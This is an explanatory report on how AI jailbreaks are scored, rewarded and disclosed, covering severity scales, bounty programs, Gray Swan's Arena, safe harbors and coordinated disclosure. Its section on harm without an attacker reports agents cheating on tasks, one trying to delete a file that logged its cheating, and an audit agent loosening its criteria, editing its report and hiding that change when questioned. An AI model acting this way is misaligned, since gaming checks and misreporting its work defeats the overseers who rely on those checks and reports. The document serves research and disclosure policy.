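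In early July 2026, after the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
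- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Assessors may not lower this level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

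Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month when no other tool could. The attacker would have gained a great deal, and the jailbreak would score as severe. The same behavior today would score CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

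Amazon's finding would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. The rule is sensible, since an attacker has little reason to jailbreak a guarded model for help that an unguarded one gives freely. But Anthropic wrote it just after a dispute in which it had defended itself with the same argument. The rule also makes one company's score depend on its competitors, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 is rated less severe as rivals release stronger models with weaker safeguards, even if Anthropic changes nothing.

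Resilient Cyber objected instead that the four criteria, as Anthropic first outlined them on June 30, leave out what a jailbroken model can access. Jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models are being judged. It prefers the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a broader project at the security non-profit OWASP. The project's founding members include the article's author and a representative of Anthropic.

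CNAS proposed that the government do the assessing, with CAISI and the National Security Agency receiving and reproducing reports. The proposal's four axes overlap with Anthropic's but include "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. This partly addresses Resilient Cyber's first complaint.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's axes, so the system may be the draft's successor, though AI companies would still control the scale.

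Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 alongside this work. Neither post introducing the channel mentions payment, so it may accept reports without offering a bounty. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to begin mitigating the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

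### Harmful behavior without an attacker

All of these scales measure what a jailbreak gives an attacker. They are of little use when a model deceives its own user or an agent exceeds its instructions unprompted. Such behavior is common enough to measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

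Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behavior, offered to pay the public for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Its Misalignment Bounty ran from August 5 to September 9, 2025. Each entrant submitted a prompt, a description and a self-contained software environment in which Palisade could rerun the case. Palisade ran an agent based on o3 in each environment and used a language model to search the logs for genuine misalignment. People then reviewed all the examples.

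It received 295 submissions and awarded nine prizes: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. The total of $3,750 is less than many companies pay for a single serious software flaw.

In the winning case, Palisade's agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, without writing a program, but it wrote one anyway. When the puzzle software detected this and created a file recording the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file. In another case, an agent auditing financial transactions failed an automated check because it had flagged too few anomalies. It loosened the definition of an anomaly and edited its report to show five instead of none. The agent also found and fixed a real bug in the audit software, but when questioned afterwards, it did not mention changing the definition.

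Palisade could rerun and judge these cases, which partly answers the worry about reproducibility. Its eight criteria were less like a security team's. They included real harm and plausibility, but also novelty and "viral potential", because Palisade wanted examples that would raise public awareness. A company deciding what to fix first would care more about how often the behavior occurs in normal use. The bounty could not show that, because entrants could keep adjusting a scenario until the agent misbehaved, and Turtayev and colleagues did not test how the agents would respond to different wording.

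Whether misbehavior occurs "without an attacker" is also a matter of degree. Palisade asked for misbehavior that arose without contrived prompts, yet some winning prompts contained nudges. One threatened the agent with punishment for failure and included a scripted second agent that urged it to help them both escape. The audit agent faced milder pressure from a check that it could pass only by finding more anomalies. Many real workplaces have similar checks, so the audit case is the more useful warning. It would still have trouble meeting OpenAI's test of material harm, because the transactions were test data and nobody lost money.

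## How do outside researchers take part, and what may they publish?

An outside researcher who catches an AI agent loosening its own audit rules could report this to the company that made the agent, to a contest, or to a firm that buys such reports. The choice affects whether they get paid and how much they may say publicly.

### Ways in

The security bounties are the easiest to join. Anthropic asks testers to open accounts under a HackerOne email address and to attach their HackerOne username to every request, presumably so its staff can tell them from real intruders. Testers have to stop once they have shown a flaw exists, and they may not keep any data they come across.

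The jailbreak rounds are more selective. In 2024, Anthropic sought experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. The May 2025 round began with people from the earlier program, though others could apply. Anthropic said it kept the round invitation-only so it could give timely feedback.

OpenAI also vets applicants for its private campaigns on biological risk. It has a separate network of outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI commissions their work and chooses who does it, and some members work as few as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Bounty hunters have more freedom than these red-teamers to decide what to attack.

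People without an invitation can email a jailbreak to Anthropic, but its published instructions give different addresses. The HackerOne policy of May 2026 lists one, and the Transparency Hub, a page on which Anthropic describes its safety practices, listed another in July. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also has a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Anthropic accepts reports of these even from people who only saw them on social media or a forum. It advertises no reward for emailed jailbreaks or for reports made through the form.

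0DIN, which belongs to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, pays for ordinary jailbreaks. Its *Program Scope* covers models from more than a dozen developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A jailbreak earns $500 to $1,000. Escaping the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which a model runs code) earns $2,500, and extracting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, earns $15,000. For most Claude models, 0DIN does not accept jailbreaks that unlock only information about illicit substances. 0DIN pays far less than the labs offer for universal jailbreaks, so a researcher who has one would do better to seek an invitation to a lab's program.

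### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a startup that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, has run a public contest called the Arena since September 2024. Entrants compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that a redesigned version opened on October 20 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The first competition covered prompt injection, and Gray Swan planned to add scenarios each week until November 2.

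Entrants work in simulated environments, so a hijacked agent should not be able to do real damage. A human has to direct each agent under test. Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

Contestants used to need little technical skill, and the best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more preparation than fooling a chatbot, and Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson thinks it would have shrunk if the company had not worked to keep them.

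The new version therefore has beginners' challenges, training certificates and a way for top performers to join real testing projects. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan needs recruits, so he has a reason to be encouraging, but the lawyer's success suggests he may be right.

### What a useful report contains

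Anthropic asks anyone who emails a jailbreak to include enough detail for its staff to replicate it. For the 2024 round, it also wanted flaws that produced a variety of harmful outputs. Axios reported that a single, unrepeatable leak of credit card information would not have qualified. OpenAI also judges reports to its Safety Bug Bounty by how often the problem occurs and whether the harm is material, and it gives its top reward only to reports that recommend a fix.

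A report that satisfied all of these rules would contain:

- the exact prompts and any files the model read, with the model's version and settings
- how many times the researcher tried, and how many attempts worked
- the range of harmful requests that the method unlocks
- what harm could follow, and whether a search engine or an unguarded model gives the same help
- a suggested remedy, if the researcher has one

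Researchers can easily leave out the number of attempts, because once an attack works they may save only that conversation. Without a record of the failures, triage staff can't tell whether the attack works nine times in ten or once in a hundred. Reports of leaked data also need outside evidence that the data are real.

### The legal risk

AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users to bypass safeguards or to ask for certain dangerous material. Testing a safeguard means attempting at least one of these, so the company can close the tester's account and might also sue. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

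Security researchers have had some protection from criminal charges since 2022, when the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. HackerOne defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make people safer.

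The dispute over whether model behavior counts as a vulnerability therefore also matters legally. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will reveal another customer's files is plainly testing security, but one who measures how often it deceives its own user may not be. HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI, and its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

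A federal policy on prosecution also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Researchers who test a chatbot through their own accounts are probably more likely to lose them than to be prosecuted.

HackerOne's answer was a standard safe harbor, a promise from a company not to punish researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. A company that adopts it agrees to:

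- treat good-faith AI research as authorized, and take no legal action over it
- exempt researchers from some restrictions in its terms of service
- support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work

The framework explicitly covers attempts to bypass safeguards and tests of unintended outputs. HackerOne thinks a company should not decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively.

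Adopting the framework does not change a program's scope. A company could promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still refuse to pay for it. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. If a shop builds its customer service bot on Claude, a promise from Anthropic would not stop the shop from suing someone who attacked the bot.

### Which labs have adopted it?

Anthropic apparently had not adopted the framework by May 7, 2026, since the AI safe harbor field in its HackerOne record from that date is empty. This evidence is weak because the field for HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers conventional security research and is on by default for new programs, is also empty. HackerOne offers the framework to its own customers, and OpenAI runs its bounties through Bugcrowd, so OpenAI would probably have to write its own equivalent promise. Neither lab had responded to CyberScoop's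 request for comment when CyberScoop published its article on the framework's launch.

Anthropic has its own safe harbor and will not take legal action over research that follows its policy. But it reserves the "sole determination" of whether a researcher made a good-faith effort, which HackerOne advises against. The policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether it protects someone who tests Claude's safeguards without an invitation.

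In a 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and co-authors called for a legal safe harbor to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from account suspensions. They suggested that companies could let trusted institutions such as universities vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

Anthropic's promise not to sue meets part of the legal request, but its coverage is clear only for conventional security research. The policy does not protect anyone from suspension. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program comes closest to a technical safe harbor. Through it, security professionals can apply to do legitimate work that Anthropic's safeguards would otherwise restrict. But Anthropic decides who qualifies, and the program is meant to let defenders use the models, not to let outsiders test the safeguards.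 Companies do permit testing in private jailbreak rounds, but only by people they have picked.

### What researchers may publish

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. But its policy bars researchers from telling the public or any third party that a vulnerability exists until they have written confirmation from Anthropic, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. Anthropic itself may share a report's contents with others to fix the flaw.

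When a flaw affects several companies, an exception lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, and Anthropic promises never to restrict this. Anthropic (2026) told researchers under an earlier disclosure policy to send a separate report to each affected company. The program under that policy stopped taking submissions in May, when Anthropic moved security reports to the bounty.

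These rules concern vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, so they might not bind someone who emails a jailbreak. For the same reason, the safe harbor might not protect that person, so a cautious researcher would ask first.

Private rounds can be stricter. OpenAI made participants in its GPT-5 biology campaign sign a confidentiality agreement. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI labs, sometimes with unguarded models, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic announced its May 2025 round without mentioning confidentiality terms. Such agreements make sense when testers may produce real weapons information, but they let the company decide whether the public hears about a failure.

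### Why coordinated disclosure fits jailbreaks poorly

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing only after it has had time to fix it. This worked well for Hacktron's intrusion, because OpenAI had fixed the login flaw weeks before the researchers published.

There may never be a safe time to publish a jailbreak, because no fix is complete and the original technique may work again on a new model. Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing a software flaw, because it may just be text that anyone can copy. Users can often protect themselves from a software flaw by installing an update, but the public can do nothing about somebody else's jailbreak.

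Coordinating with several developers adds to the difficulty. If a technique works on eight companies' services, the researcher has to contact all eight, and the first to fix it may be ready for publication months before the last. Some developers also release their models' weights for anyone to download, and they can't update the copies people already have.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks and how to mitigate them, and cited coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity as a precedent. The Frontier Model Forum now gives its members a way to share such information. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to include a broader range of outside parties.

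There are still good reasons to publish. A company that faces no deadline or publicity has less reason to fix a flaw quickly. Businesses that build on a model need to know about its weaknesses. Secrecy also may not keep a technique from criminals, who can find it themselves or read about it on a forum.

Publication also lets outsiders check claims about severity. Most of the experts who signed the open letter during the Fable 5 dispute had not read the research that led to the ban. Even a partial published account would have let more people judge whether the jailbreak was serious. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that non-technical decision-makers seemed ready to ban any model that can help secure code.

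Most of these benefits do not require publishing the working prompts. A researcher could report which models failed, what kind of harm the jailbreak made possible and how each company responded, while keeping the method private. This would help attackers a little, but much less than publishing the method would. A rule against revealing even that a flaw exists prevents this compromise.

### Three attempts at disclosure

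The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) tried something close to that compromise with the two jailbreaks it made public in 2025. It gave Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI 50 days' notice, Meta 38 days and X 17 days. The note it published on April 25 outlined both techniques without giving complete prompts.

The note includes a statement from DeepSeek, but its entries for the other six companies record that CERT/CC had received none. Yet the note's summary says "various affected vendors" provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. The entries may be incomplete, or some companies may have replied informally. Either way, customers cannot tell from the note which services were fixed.

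Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing methods soon after new models come out, said in July 2026 that a universal jailbreak would stay private for a disclosure period. The outcome is unclear. Withholding a method gives the model's developer time to respond, but the public has to trust the claim until someone else can test the method.

David Kuszmar reported Inception, one of the two jailbreaks in the CERT/CC note. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, describes what followed. Working with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's CERT, Kuszmar had found seven jailbreaks. Two of them worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked those two as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market listing, Kuszmar tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. According to Kuszmar, Anthropic did not answer follow-up reports.

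If that account is right, Anthropic may never have fixed the jailbreak, or may have fixed it on one model and lost the fix in a later one. "Resolved" may also have meant only that staff had closed the report. It is also hard to judge how serious the jailbreaks were. The seven jailbreaks produced recipes for Molotov cocktails and methamphetamine, which are fairly easy to find elsewhere, but also advice on enriching uranium for weapons, which falls within the nuclear risks that Anthropic says it guards against most closely.

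Anthropic could catch this kind of lapse with little effort by rerunning the prompts from closed reports on every new model, as 0DIN does with its catalog. A researcher who gets no reply has fewer options, because Anthropic's security rules would not let them publish without written confirmation, however long the flaw remained.
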